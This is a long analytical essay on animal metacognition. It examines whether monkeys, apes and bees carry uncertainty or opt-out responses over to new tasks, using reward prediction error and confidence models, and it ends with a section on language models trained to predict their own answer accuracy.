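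Proust dismisses ascent routines as a shallow, purely verbal form of self-knowledge. Langland-Hassan asks what a deeper form would let anyone do, and notes that there seems to be no nonverbal test for it. His proposal gives researchers a reason to study opting out even if opting out is entirely first-order, but it does not make the monkey's judgement self-directed. Looking out of the window is also a stage in learning what you believe about the weather, but the looking is directed at the weather rather than at your beliefs.

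Carruthers and Williams have since accepted that animals may have a limited form of metacognition, representing some of their own states without any model of their own minds. They still deny that the usual behavioural tests reveal even a simple model of the animal's own mind. But they now think that failed memory searches involve a signal meaning roughly "unknown", and that animals decide how much mental effort to make by using a graded signal of how much of their executive resources they are using.

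An effort signal could easily support transfer, since difficult displays, tones and memories may all demand effort. It would also be about the animal, and not only the task, because it measures the animal's use of its own resources. That would be true even if only one task ever triggered the signal, so transfer is not what would make it about the animal.

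## The objection that self-evaluation need not be general

Someone might be good at sensing when a forgotten name is about to come back to her but have no idea how well she judges distances. Her sense about names seems to be a judgement of her own memory, even though it doesn't help her judge her other abilities. If a signal this narrow can be self-evaluation, a system could fail every transfer test and still evaluate itself.

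### An error signal about an expectation

Shea (2014), in *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational*, argues that some very simple brain signals are metarepresentations. A reward prediction error is the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected. If V is the expected reward for an action and r is the reward that arrives, the error δ and the corrected expectation are

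δ = r − V

new V = V + α × δ

where α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far one surprise changes the expectation.

Suppose a monkey expects four drops of juice for pulling a lever and gets six. The error is +2, and with a learning rate of 0.25 the expectation rises to 4.5. If the monkey had expected eight drops, the same six would have produced an error of −2 and lowered the expectation to 7.5. The error signal therefore depends on what the monkey expected as well as on how much juice it got.

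Computer scientists devised this kind of learning rule, and in the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found that dopamine neurons in the midbrain of monkeys behave much as it predicts. The monkeys had learned that juice came about a second after a cue. The neurons fired more at the cue but did not respond to the juice that followed. They did respond to juice that came without the cue, and when the cue came but the juice didn't, their firing dropped at the moment the juice was due. Starkweather and Uchida, in *Dopamine Reward Prediction Errors*, call the correspondence with the theory exceptional.

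Shea counts a state as a metarepresentation if its correctness depends on the content of another representation. Merely concerning a representation is not enough. Noticing that a shopping list has too few eggs on it is about the list's content, whereas noticing that it is in pencil is about the list but not its content. This condition is stricter than the reading that worried Kanai and colleagues, on which one network's output represents another's just because it is computed from the other's.

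The reward prediction error meets the stricter test if it has the content that Shea gives it. He thinks it represents that the expected reward differs from the current feedback by a certain amount, and also carries an instruction to revise the expectation up or down in proportion.

He infers the signal's content from its function using *teleosemantics*, the view that what a signal represents depends on what it is for. Pain and Mann (2024), in *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing*, explain the view in terms of a sender and a receiver. The receiver has a job to do but cannot directly observe the conditions that affect its success, so it relies on a signal. The signal represents the condition that explains why relying on it helps. Here the job is to make the expectation more accurate. Raising the expectation after a positive error helps when the expectation was too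 low, so the signal's content concerns the expectation.

Correlation alone cannot show that a confidence signal represents the animal's own decision. A brain state that regularly follows another carries information about both the earlier state and whatever in the world caused that state. Sebastián and Artiga argue in *Can Informational Theories account for Metarepresentation?* that statistical dependence alone cannot show which of the two the later state represents. Similarly, a neuron whose activity varies with accuracy might represent the animal's decision, or it might represent the display even though the decision drives its activity.

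A critic could still give the error signal a first-order reading, on which +2 means that the lever has just given two drops more than it usually does. But suppose the lever always gives six drops and the monkey wrongly expects four. The signal is then +2, which is false on this reading because the lever has given its usual amount. Yet the signal works as it should, because it moves the expectation towards the truth. On Shea's reading, the signal is correct. The critic could reply that the signal represents nothing and simply pushes the expectation up, but the same could be said of many signals that neuroscientists treat as representations.

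Dopamine neurons respond to many kinds of reward, so this signal is not narrow in practice. But Shea's argument would also apply to an animal with one lever and one expectation. If he is right, a signal with a single source and a single use can be about another of the system's own representations. This would be a limited kind of self-evaluation, though, because the prediction error appears only once the animal finds out what reward it is getting, which is too late to help it decide whether to answer.

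### Inferring how one's own decision went

Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, model a kind of self-evaluation that can happen before feedback. In their example, a person judges whether a stimulus is moving left or right. She receives a noisy sample of evidence, X_act, and answers "right" if it is above zero and "left" if it is below.

In their first-order model, as under Rule B, one sample determines both her answer and her confidence. The further the sample lies from zero, the more confident she is. Her confidence therefore cannot fall below 0.5, so she can never conclude that her answer is probably wrong. But people often realise they have made a mistake just after pressing a key.

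In the second-order model, her confidence comes from a second sample, X_conf, which is correlated with the first but not identical to it. It might come from a parallel pathway in the brain or be a noisy copy of the first sample. She then uses her own answer as a clue to what the first sample was. If s is the true direction and a is her answer, then

P(s | X_conf, a) ∝ P(s | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, s)

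The first factor is what the second sample indicates about the stimulus. The second factor is how likely her decision system was to give this answer if the stimulus was moving in direction s. To calculate that likelihood, she needs to estimate how noisy the system is and how closely its sample matches the one she is using now. Fleming and Daw point out that she could use the same calculation to judge someone else's answer.

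For example, let the samples average +1 for rightward motion and −1 for leftward motion, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let the correlation between their errors be 0.6. Suppose the second sample is 0, which favors neither direction. If the motion was rightward, the first sample would then average 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.8, so she would have answered "right" with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69. If the motion was leftward, she would have answered "right" with probability 0.31. So if she did answer "right", her confidence should be 0.69, because she knows that her decisions are usually correct, even though she has no other evidence about the motion.

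| Sample used for confidence | Answer | First-order confidence | Second-order confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +1 | Right | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| +1 | Left | Cannot occur | 0.34 |

In the bottom row, she makes a mistake and notices it. A simpler model could also explain this. In that model, she gains more evidence after answering, decides that the motion was probably rightward and sees that this conflicts with her answer. If she used only the second sample, her confidence in "left" would be 0.12. In the second-order model it is 0.34, because her answer is some evidence that the motion was leftward.

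This partly answers Perner's Challenge, the suggestion that an animal might only be judging how hard the task is. Fleming and Daw contrast "inferring the state of the decider" with merely being sensitive to difficulty. The second-order calculation includes an estimate of the decision system's reliability, which a judgement about the stimulus alone does not need.

The difference is hard to detect in behaviour. All of the models that Fleming and Daw compare are consistent with confidence that rises on easier trials for correct answers and falls for errors, as in the rat neurons that Masset and colleagues recorded. A better test is whether giving an answer changes a person's confidence. Fleming and Daw discuss an experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues in which people judged whether a word was the solution to an anagram. Confidence ratings given after the decision distinguished correct answers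 from errors better than ratings given before it. The model also predicts lower confidence after a decision, and the ratings were lower, but not significantly.

*Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* reports two further experiments in which people's confidence tracked their accuracy better when they had information about their own response. These results suggest that people sometimes treat their own actions as evidence. However, having to decide might also improve their ratings by making them think harder about the question.

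The second-order model does not require more than one task. It needs a second sample, a record of the answer and some beliefs about the noise in one decision system. A brain that had these only for visual motion could still evaluate its judgements of unfamiliar faint or fast motion, so it would not be following a stimulus-bound rule. It might still fail with tones, because it would lack beliefs about the noise in its hearing. Similarly, a tennis coach who can tell when one particular player has misjudged a serve is evaluating that player, even if she is bad at judging anyone else. Fleming and Daw suggest that second-order computation may underlie self-evaluation in a range of domains, but that is a hypothesis about how widely brains use it.

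The model does require more than sensitivity to one's own noise. *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing* found that people's ratings of how much control they felt over an action changed with the noise in what they sensed. A first-order explanation would require only that noisy cues had less influence on the ratings, while a second-order explanation would require people to estimate the noise. The paper concludes that the ratings were not metacognitive.

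### Monitoring one ability but not another

The tip-of-the-tongue state is a familiar case of narrow self-monitoring. A person feels sure she knows a word but cannot produce it. She can often give its first letter or number of syllables, which suggests that the feeling has some basis. The feeling concerns her memory for one word and has no obvious counterpart in judging whether a tone is high or low.

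Shea has since defended a view that fits such cases. He argues that a feeling about a mental process can be more than first-order because it concerns the process it regulates, even if the thinker cannot reflect on her own mind. His example is a feeling of reliability that attaches to a step in reasoning. On this view, the feeling is metacognitive because of its relation to that one step. Still, a tip-of-the-tongue state might come from a broader system that also produces other feelings of knowing, so its narrow subject does not show that its mechanism is narrow.

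Brain damage provides more striking examples. After a stroke, some patients deny that their left arm is paralysed (*anosognosia*). Neurologists have described patients who deny the paralysis but acknowledge that they have lost sight on the left side, and others who acknowledge the paralysis but deny the loss of sight. In *blindsight*, people with damage to the visual cortex can guess correctly about things in the blind part of their visual field far more often than by chance. Fleming and Daw note that these people cannot tell which of their guesses are right, and suggest that the evidence behind the guesses does not reach the process that produces confidence.

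A patient may know that she cannot see on the left yet be unaware that her arm is paralysed. She could still have a single monitor for everything, which works normally but gets no information about her arm, just as an attentive guard misses whatever happens in front of a broken camera. But such cases do count against a very strict version of the transfer criterion, because the patient is evaluating her own sight even though she fails to notice her paralysis.

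Researchers have also looked for separate abilities in healthy animals. Cai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, compared perception and memory in four macaques. In the perception task, the monkeys saw two pictures and had to choose the one with the higher resolution (or, for some monkeys, the lower). In the memory task, they watched a four-second film clip and then had to choose the earlier of two frames. To earn water for a correct answer, a monkey had to keep its hand on the chosen picture for about 5 to 11 seconds. As in the rat experiments, willingness to wait served as the measure of confidence.

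They scored each monkey's *metacognitive efficiency*, meta-d′/d′, where d′ measures how well the monkey does the primary task. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal observer would need for its confidence to separate right answers from errors as well as the monkey's does. A monkey with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1 has an efficiency of 0.5, so its confidence reflects only part of the information behind its answers. Dividing by d′ matters because confidence is usually more informative when the task is easier.

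All four monkeys had informative confidence in both tasks. Their daily accuracy was correlated across the two tasks (r = 0.27, p = 0.015), but their metacognitive efficiency was not (r = 0.11, p = 0.32). The gap in efficiency between the tasks was also larger than when the researchers shuffled the task labels. They conclude that macaque metacognition is highly specific to each domain.

The correlation is weak support for that conclusion. It rests on 80 pairs of daily scores from only four monkeys. Each monkey did one task for 20 days and the other in a separate block, so the two scores in a pair came from different days, and unusual alertness on one day could affect only one of them. Any correlation would have had to come mainly from lasting differences between the monkeys, and four monkeys are too few to measure those well.

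Even a much larger study of this kind could not show whether the tasks share a mechanism. Suppose each monkey's efficiency is the sum of a part that depends on a shared mechanism and a part that depends on the task and on measurement error. If the shared part has variance 1 and the rest has variance 8 and is independent between tasks, the expected correlation is 1/(1 + 8), or 0.11, even though the shared mechanism contributes to every score. If that mechanism worked equally well in every monkey, the correlation would be zero. Two separate mechanisms could also produce correlated scores if tiredness impaired both.

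Cai and colleagues also say that their monkeys generalised their metacognitive ability between memory and perception. The monkeys first practised holding their hand on the screen while choosing between a white and a yellow rectangle, and later used the same response informatively with pictures and film clips. This is compatible with the other finding, because a signal can carry over to a new task even if an animal's skill at monitoring one task is a poor predictor of its skill at monitoring another.

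In a second experiment, which bears more directly on mechanisms, the researchers applied a magnetic pulse to part of the prefrontal cortex in two of the monkeys. A pulse 100 milliseconds after the pictures appeared lowered the monkeys' metacognitive efficiency without making their answers less accurate. This suggests that judging the pictures and evaluating that judgement depend on partly different processes. But the experiment used only the perception task, so it doesn't show whether the same area is involved in evaluating memories.

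### Why swatting a fly is a problem

If a narrow signal can be self-evaluation just because it is about another of the system's states, far too much may qualify. When someone swats at a fly, her brain predicts the sensations the movement will produce, compares them with the actual sensations and corrects the movement. The result of the comparison is about the prediction, much as a reward prediction error is about an expected reward. Langland-Hassan objects that if representing the content of one's own mental state is enough for metacognition, "fly-swatting and jump-roping become metacognitive events". He thinks researchers would then have lost sight of their goal of understanding how an organism knows its own mind, though he calls the question delicate.

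Pain and Mann's work shows how widely the problem could apply. They apply Shea's argument to *predictive processing*, a theory on which the brain is a hierarchy of models. Each model predicts the activity of the one below it and receives an error signal in return. Pain and Mann argue that these error signals are metarepresentations too. Suppose someone wakes in the night, seems to see an intruder in the corner and then realises that it is a pile of clothes. On this theory, correcting the mistake involves metarepresentations at many levels, most of which she will never notice. Pain and Mann do not treat this theory as settled, but if it is correct, almost all perception and action involves metarepresentation.

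One could accept this result about metarepresentation and still deny that it settles what self-evaluation is. Shea's argument is about the content of a signal and does not imply that dopamine neurons give an animal knowledge of itself. On this view, self-evaluation requires a self-directed signal that also meets some further condition.

Generality is the wrong test for self-evaluation. Comparing predicted with actual sensations probably helps with reaching, throwing and skipping as well as with swatting flies. Dopamine error signals can come from many kinds of reward and can correct expectations about many actions, so their sources are at least as varied as those of a monkey's confidence. Requiring generality might therefore count both signals as self-evaluation. It might also exclude the feeling that a name is about to come back, which seems a much better example of self-evaluation than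 either.

A more promising condition is that the whole agent has access to the signal. The error signal in the arm's movement corrects the arm before the person can use it for anything else. If she notices that she keeps missing and puts on her glasses, she is using information about her performance to decide what to do. The feeling that a name is about to come back is available in this way from the start. She can keep searching her memory, ask a friend or bet that she will remember the name by dinner. Shea and Heyes propose a similar test for conscious memory, which requires that an animal be able to use a representation of its memory to control a range of actions.

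Under this proposal, self-evaluation needs both a signal about the system's own states or performance and an agent that can use it. Access to a signal would not be enough by itself, since a monkey can also use its memory of a red square to guide many actions, and that memory is about the square rather than the monkey's own states or performance.

This affects which transfer tests matter. Ben, the imaginary monkey whose signal had one source but many uses, has better access to his signal than Ada has to hers, which had many sources but only one use. Ada's signal may be as closed off from her other decisions as the error signals that steer a person's arm. Yet Ada, not Ben, would pass the usual transfer test, in which only the primary task changes.

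Generality of use is much closer to access, but the two differ because the number of decisions a signal guides also depends on which decisions the animal faces. A monkey that is only ever offered an escape flag in the laboratory can show only one use for a signal, even if it could put the signal to many. New uses are better understood as evidence of access, and they may be the best evidence there is for an animal that cannot report its confidence. They also leave the boundary vague, since nobody has said how many kinds of decision a signal must be open to before the whole animal, and not just a part of it, has access to the signal.

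## Do animals carry an uncertainty response over to new tasks?

Rhesus monkeys carry an uncertainty response over to new tasks at least some of the time. In several experiments, monkeys that had learned to decline trials or bet on their answers in one task soon used the same response sensibly in another. But in the most detailed of these studies, the first attempts at transfer went badly. There is also little evidence from other species.

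### Betting on an answer

In 2007 Nate Kornell, Lisa Son and Herbert Terrace published an experiment in which two male rhesus monkeys bet on their own answers. After answering, but before learning whether he was right, each monkey touched one of two icons. The high-risk icon earned him three tokens if his answer was right and lost him three if it was wrong. The low-risk icon earned him one token either way. The monkeys could exchange tokens for food.

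If p is the chance that the answer is right, the high-risk bet is worth an average of

3p − 3(1 − p) = 6p − 3

tokens. This beats the sure token only when p is above two thirds.

The monkeys first learned to bet on their perceptual judgements about the length of lines, the number of items and the size of circles. They then began a memory task, in which they saw six pictures one after another and had to find one of them among nine. A guess would be right one time in nine, so a high-risk bet on it would lose more than two tokens on average. On the first day of the memory task, the monkeys made high-risk bets more often after right answers than after wrong ones.

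Hampton accepts that this transfer rules out cues tied to particular stimuli. Competition between responses doesn't explain the result either, because the monkey had already answered when he placed his bet. But a habit of betting low after slow answers could still explain it, since long pauses went with both wrong answers and low bets.

One could check this by comparing the bets on right and wrong answers that took equally long. If the bets still differed, slowness could not fully explain them. Other monkeys seem not to need this cue. Subias and colleagues report that in Cai and colleagues' experiment, where monkeys showed their confidence by waiting for a reward, the monkeys relied on reaction time only when magnetic stimulation had disrupted part of their prefrontal cortex.

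Kornell, Son and Terrace also let monkeys ask for help on a task in which they had to touch four pictures in a fixed order. On some trials, the monkeys could request a hint, which made a border blink around the next correct picture. A monkey that took a hint earned a banana pellet instead of an M&M. Over four sessions with the same pictures, the monkeys requested fewer hints as they got better at the sequence without them. This is a new use for confidence, but the monkeys learned the hint response separately, so the result does not show that the signal behind their bets was also available for requesting hints.

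### Declining without trial-by-trial feedback

In *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) immediately generalize the uncertain response* (2006), Washburn, Smith and Shields tested four monkeys that could already use an "uncertain" response. They added this response to two tasks the monkeys knew. One was a matching task with mirror images. The other was two-choice discrimination learning, in which an animal learns by trial and error which of two stimuli earns a reward. Without further training, the monkeys used the response significantly less often on trials where they might have known the answer.

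The first time a monkey sees a new pair of stimuli, it can only guess, so declining the trial is sensible. But Crystal and Foote's associative model predicts the same choice, because the monkey has not yet been rewarded for choosing either stimulus.

The second trial with each pair could separate these explanations. A monkey that picks the wrong stimulus on the first trial has enough information to know that the other one is right, but it has never earned a reward for choosing either. If it goes by what it knows, it should answer on the second trial, whereas under the simplest version of the associative model it should still tend to decline. The test would need monkeys with enough practice at such problems to learn from a single mistake.

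In *Beyond stimulus cues and reinforcement signals* (2010), Couchman and colleagues combined transfer with delayed feedback. They gave people and monkeys a series of uncertainty tasks of different kinds. As in the 2006 density experiment, feedback came only at the end of each block, in a rearranged order. Both species still declined the hardest trials.

This makes it unlikely that the monkeys learned new rules tied to particular stimuli, but a monkey could have learned in an earlier task to decline after hesitating, and it could apply that rule in the new task without feedback. The monkeys may also have been judging the difficulty of the trial or the risk of answering.

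Two further studies changed the conditions of memory tests. *Rhesus monkeys (Macaca mulatta) show robust evidence for memory awareness* (Templer and Hampton, 2012) reports that monkeys succeeded on several generalisation tests. According to Subias and colleagues, monkeys in this and similar work declined tests more often after longer delays or when they had seen no picture to remember.

The other study, from 2010, resembles a test that Shea and Heyes had proposed the year before. Washburn and colleagues used magnetic stimulation to disrupt a monkey's memory directly, and he still used the escape response appropriately. He could not have learned from the screen that his memory was weak. But a monkey can hear the click of a magnetic pulse and feel it on his scalp, so the sham treatments that Shea and Heyes called for are important. The study also tested only one monkey, which is a very small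 sample.

### Brown's series of transfer tests

Emily Brown's series of experiments is the most complete study of how transfer develops. She described it in her 2015 thesis and published it with Templer and Hampton in 2017. The subjects were 12 male rhesus monkeys with a year's experience of computerised tests. Six had already faced this kind of choice in Templer and Hampton's experiments.

On each trial, a target and three distractors appeared in the corners of a touchscreen. In the first task, the target was a circle of constant size and the distractors were matching circles, either larger or smaller than the target. At the hardest of the five difficulty levels, all four circles were identical, so the monkey had a one-in-four chance of guessing right.

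A correct answer earned two food pellets, an error brought a timeout, and declining earned one pellet. On a third of the trials, the monkey had to take the test. If only pellets matter, the monkey should decline whenever its chance of being right is below 50%. At the hardest level, answering earns an average of half a pellet. Some monkeys still did not decline when they should have, so Brown lengthened their timeouts, eventually to as much as four minutes.

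Eight of the 12 monkeys learned to decline the hardest trials much more often than the easiest. The other four never did, and they took no part in the transfer tests. The transfer results therefore come only from monkeys that had already learned the response.

Even these eight may have been relying on cues in the display. They were more accurate overall on tests they chose to take, but only because they avoided the harder levels. Within each level, they did no better on chosen tests than on forced ones (p = 0.79). A monkey that could tell when it had seen a particular display badly should have done somewhat better on chosen tests at the middle levels. Brown suggests that trials within a level varied little and that differences between levels were much more obvious. A monkey could also do well by declining the test whenever all four circles looked alike.

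For each transfer test, the monkeys first learned the new primary task without the decline response. They also had to show that they still declined sensibly on a task they already knew. Brown then added the decline response to the new task and analysed only the first session. In the first three new tasks, the monkeys had to pick out a target by its brightness, the length of an arc and the rotation of a dot pattern, respectively.

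The monkey then took a memory test. It saw one of four familiar pictures, waited between 0.2 and 48 seconds, and then had to find that picture among all four. In the final experiment, it had to accept or decline the test before the four pictures appeared.

| New task | Monkeys | Declining varied with difficulty | Hardest trials declined more than easiest | Effect size | Accuracy on chosen and forced tests differed |
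|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 8 | p = 0.08 | p = 0.13 | 0.6 | p = 0.09 |
| Arc length | 7 | p = 0.06 | p < 0.05 | 0.9 | p = 0.22 |
| Rotation | 7 | p < 0.05 | p < 0.05 | 1.1 | p < 0.05 |
| Memory, choice during test | 7 | p < 0.01 | p < 0.01 | 2.9 | p = 0.06 |
| Memory, choice before test | 6 | p < 0.01 | p = 0.06 | 1.0 | p = 0.12 |

The effect sizes are calculated from Brown's t statistics. Each is the average difference in how often the monkeys declined the hardest and easiest trials, divided by the standard deviation of that difference across monkeys.

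The brightness test failed for the group as a whole. When they had the option, the monkeys declined 69% of trials, compared with 40% in the size task, and two declined every time. Without those two, declining did vary significantly with difficulty. But excluding monkeys after seeing their results makes the remaining group look better than a fresh sample would.

Brown describes the rotation test as the first robust transfer. It was the first to give significant results on all three comparisons, but its effect size is close to that of the arc-length test. With only seven monkeys, small differences can move a p-value across 0.05. The improvement from brightness to arc length may also partly reflect a change in the group. One of the two monkeys that had declined every brightness trial left the study before the arc-length test because he completed trials too slowly.

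The memory task produced by far the largest effect. The same four pictures appeared on every trial, so the monkeys could not have been responding to how similar the options looked. They might have used the length of the delay as a cue, but Brown thinks this is unlikely to explain rapid transfer because the earlier tasks had no delays.

However, Crystal and Foote's model fits this result well. The monkeys had practised the memory task for 20 sessions before they could decline it, which was probably enough for them to become less inclined to answer after long delays.

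The results were less clear when the monkeys had to choose before the test. Brown suggests this may be because the monkeys were used to choosing with the test in view, and the test pictures may have given them extra information, such as which one looked most familiar. Competition between responses may also have helped them when the decline key appeared alongside the pictures.

Great apes have had similar trouble. Subias and colleagues describe experiments in which orangutans and gorillas could either try to remember where food was hidden or take a smaller, certain reward. When the animals had to choose before the test, only one in each experiment avoided the trials it was likely to fail.

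A later experiment from Brown's laboratory, *Rhesus monkeys metacognitively monitor memories of the order of events*, tested a different kind of memory, memory for order. Monkeys saw five pictures in succession and then had to choose which of two had appeared first. They made more mistakes when the two had appeared close together in the sequence, and they declined those trials more often. The display does not explain this pattern, because the pictures themselves don't show how close together they appeared. But the monkeys could see the test when they decided whether to take it, so competition between responses might explain why they declined.

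### Why transfer came late

Brown considers several reasons for the poor start. The monkeys may have needed more practice with the decline response. Or its appearance in a new task may have surprised them, which could explain why they used it so much in the brightness test. The surprise would have worn off as they met the response in other tasks.

She also suggests that the monkeys learned which cue to use by working on several tasks. In the size task, the appearance of the display predicted errors and was probably easier to notice than a faint sense of uncertainty. With each new task, the monkeys' old rules about displays stopped working but uncertainty still predicted errors, so they could gradually have come to rely on uncertainty instead.

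This would explain both the weak early results and the later success with memory. But the same process would strengthen any cue the tasks shared. The similarity of the four options predicted errors in every perceptual task, and hesitation may have predicted errors in the memory test too. Varied training could therefore teach a monkey to rely on either a public cue or a private one.

The monkeys' heavy use of the decline response is also hard to interpret. It may reflect uncertainty about an unfamiliar task, or some monkeys may have preferred a steady supply of single pellets. Others may have repeated the response because they didn't know how to use it, although no monkey defaulted to always taking the test.

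Brown's experiments cannot separate practice, surprise and learning a shared cue, because all three increased together. The monkeys also met the tasks in the same order, so rotation may have suited them for some unrelated reason. A better experiment would give three groups the same number of trials with the decline response before testing them all on the same new task. The explanations make different predictions about which groups would do well:

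| Earlier training | Practice | Surprise wears off | Shared cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task of varied difficulty | Good transfer | Poor transfer | Poor transfer |
| The same task, plus easy trials in several other tasks | Good transfer | Good transfer | Poor transfer |
| Several tasks of varied difficulty | Good transfer | Good transfer | Good transfer |

The second group would get used to seeing the response in new places, but its other tasks would have no hard trials, so it could not learn that the same feeling or behaviour predicts errors in every task.

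### Whether late transfer should count

Brown counted the whole first session of each new task, not just the first trials, so the monkeys could have done some learning during it. In the size task, a session with the decline response had 180 trials. But the monkeys had needed at least 20 sessions to qualify on that task, so they are unlikely to have learned a new rule from scratch in one.

An animal that fails on its first new task and succeeds on its third is harder to interpret. If transfer is only evidence of self-evaluation, the case is not very difficult, because a rule about circles, brightness or arcs could not have guided the monkeys' choices in the rotation task, whatever guided their earlier choices.

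The result is harder to reconcile with the view that transfer is necessary for metacognition. That view seems to imply that the monkeys lacked metacognition during the brightness test and acquired it a few tasks later. But they may have had the same confidence signal throughout and only gradually learned to use it when deciding whether to decline.

There is a little evidence that such signals exist without training. Subias and colleagues mention a monkey that showed signs of frustration after failing memory tests but before getting any feedback. His reaction was spontaneous, so it did not depend on learning when to press a decline key.

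Someone who thinks transfer is necessary could require only that an animal be *able* to transfer its response after suitable training. Brown's monkeys would meet this requirement. But failures would then be much weaker evidence, because an animal that failed on three tasks might still succeed on a fourth.

Varied training may also explain transfer that looks immediate. Kornell, Son and Terrace's monkeys had bet on three kinds of perceptual judgement before they started the memory task. Kornell's 2009 review, *Metacognition in Humans and Animals*, points out that children get a lot of practice too, because adults keep asking them questions such as "Are you sure?" If this practice helps, it would be unfair to expect a monkey to transfer its response after training on only one task.

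Animals don't always start slowly on a new task, though. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, the monkeys carried their waiting response over to pictures and film clips, and their metacognitive efficiency stayed roughly level over the 20 days of each task. If they had been slowly learning when to wait in each new task, their efficiency should have risen.

### Honey bees and other animals

Clint Perry and Andrew Barron tested whether honey bees could transfer an opt-out response (*Honey bees avoiding decisions*, 2012). Free-flying bees entered a cylinder and learned to choose a shape according to whether it was above or below a black bar. The task became harder as the angle between the shape and the bar changed. A correct choice earned sweet nectar and an error brought a bitter solution, according to Macquarie University's *Honey bees demonstrate decision making process to avoid difficult choices*.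 The bees could also leave without choosing and start a new trial.

Of the 33 bees that Perry and Barron trained, 23 learned the task and could apply it to a new shape. Ten of these learned to use the exit and kept returning for at least 50 trials. The ten then learned a simpler task, and four of them carried their use of the exit over to it. Those four left more often on harder trials and did better with the exit available than without it.

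*Honey bees selectively avoid difficult choices* (2013) also reports that bees could transfer opting out to a new task, though the earlier numbers suggest that only a minority do. Those numbers also make the four bees' good performance less impressive, because Perry and Barron had grouped them together for having transferred the response. The bees took longer to opt out on harder trials, so they could have been responding to their own hesitation. Since they could leave while the choice was in front of them, a weak inclination to choose might also have been enough to make them opt out.

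Perry and Barron take the results to support some basic metacognition in bees. Anyone who thinks transfer is sufficient for self-evaluation should agree, at least about the bees that succeeded. Others may conclude that a quite simple process can produce transfer.

The rat and pigeon experiments provide little evidence about transfer. Foote and Crystal never gave their rats the chance to decline tests with new kinds of stimuli. Pigeons, as Hampton notes, have not reliably shown metacognitive behaviour even in the tasks they were trained on, so they have no established response to carry over.

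According to Subias and colleagues, capuchin monkeys show limited transfer of the decline response, but they did better in a test that used movement. After a computerised memory test, they had to go to a different place to collect any reward before they found out whether they were right. Their movements suggested that they could monitor their confidence, though less precisely and flexibly than chimpanzees in a similar test. An animal might therefore fail a transfer test because the response does not suit it, even if it has a usable confidence signal.

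Chimpanzees have succeeded with several different responses. They peek into tubes when they have not seen where food was hidden, and they set off for the food dispenser more often after correct answers than after incorrect ones. When looking takes more effort, great apes mostly skip unnecessary looks, whereas capuchins look less whether or not they saw the food being hidden. These results make it less likely that the apes are simply searching out of habit. But the tests used different responses, so they do not show that chimpanzees can carry one response from task to task.

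### The present consensus and a stricter test

In a review of primate research, Subias and colleagues report a consensus that great apes and some macaques can monitor and control some of their cognitive processes. They found the evidence on capuchins unclear, and the only lemur study they found gave no sign of metacognition. Hampton (2019) is more guarded about transfer, writing that monkeys with metacognitive skill in one domain can generalise it "at least weakly" to others.

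Subias and colleagues give their highest rating to species that succeed in several kinds of test with suitable controls. This guards against a flaw in any one test, but they acknowledge that animals might use a different strategy in each. They suggest making animals switch between tasks within a session and using computational models to predict the animals' performance across tasks.

They also question whether relying on external cues should automatically rule out metacognition, since people may use such cues to judge themselves. This is a fair objection to treating every public cue as disqualifying. Researchers still need to find out which cue an animal is using, because a rule based on the similarity of four pictures will fail when the pictures stop varying.

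One cue seems to be how clearly the animal can see the stimuli. Subias and colleagues describe an experiment by Ferrigno and colleagues in which changing the contrast of pictures changed monkeys' confidence in their memory but not their accuracy. Past rewards do not easily explain this, because the monkeys were about equally likely to be right at either contrast. They may have relied on a cue that usually goes with accuracy but did not here, such as how easy a picture is to process.

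A stricter transfer test could combine controls that researchers have mostly used separately. Monkeys would first learn to decline tests in several tasks. In a new task, they would see a display and, after it disappeared, choose whether to take the test. The answer keys would appear only after that choice, in positions that changed from trial to trial. When choosing, the monkeys could therefore not hesitate between answer keys, and no key would compete with the decline response. Delaying the feedback would stop them from learning which displays to avoid during the new task.

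To test Crystal and Foote's explanation, the experimenter could then blur some of the displays, which would lower the monkeys' accuracy without changing their record of rewards. As in the earlier example, monkeys using a fixed range of percepts would decline fewer trials near the boundary, while monkeys that registered the blur would not. Unfamiliar displays might also make monkeys decline more trials, so the experimenter would need to include an equally unfamiliar change that doesn't affect accuracy, such as a new background colour.

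## What carries over when language models are trained to predict their own accuracy

Researchers have to judge a monkey's confidence mostly from its choices. With a language model, they can read the probability it gives to each possible answer, train copies of it on different subjects, and test every copy on thousands of new questions. This lets them check which signal a trained confidence report follows, and whether it follows the same signal on a new subject.

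In early work from 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained models to predict, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. Many later studies tried to make such predictions more accurate. *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) instead examines what models learn from the training.

### Accuracy and output consistency

The experiments used 10 open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, most with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The multiple-choice questions came in five sets: academic questions with 4 or 10 options, medical questions with 4 options, and arithmetic problems with 4 or 10 options. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, so a wrong answer would usually reflect missing knowledge rather than a slip in a long argument.

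A model gives each option a probability. Its *accuracy* on a question is the probability it gives to the correct option. Its *output consistency* is how concentrated the probabilities are on one option, whether or not that option is right:

consistency = 1 − H / log M, where H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here M is the number of options and pᵢ is the probability of option i. H is the entropy, which is largest when all the options are equally likely. Consistency is therefore 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts it all on one option.

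Some made-up cases with four options show how the two measures can diverge:

| The model's state | Correct option | Other options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmly right | 0.97 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Torn between two | 0.50 | 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Guessing | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Firmly wrong | 0.01 | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

In the bottom row, the model might name Sydney as the capital of Australia. It would give the same answer about 97 times in 100, so asking it again would rarely expose the mistake.

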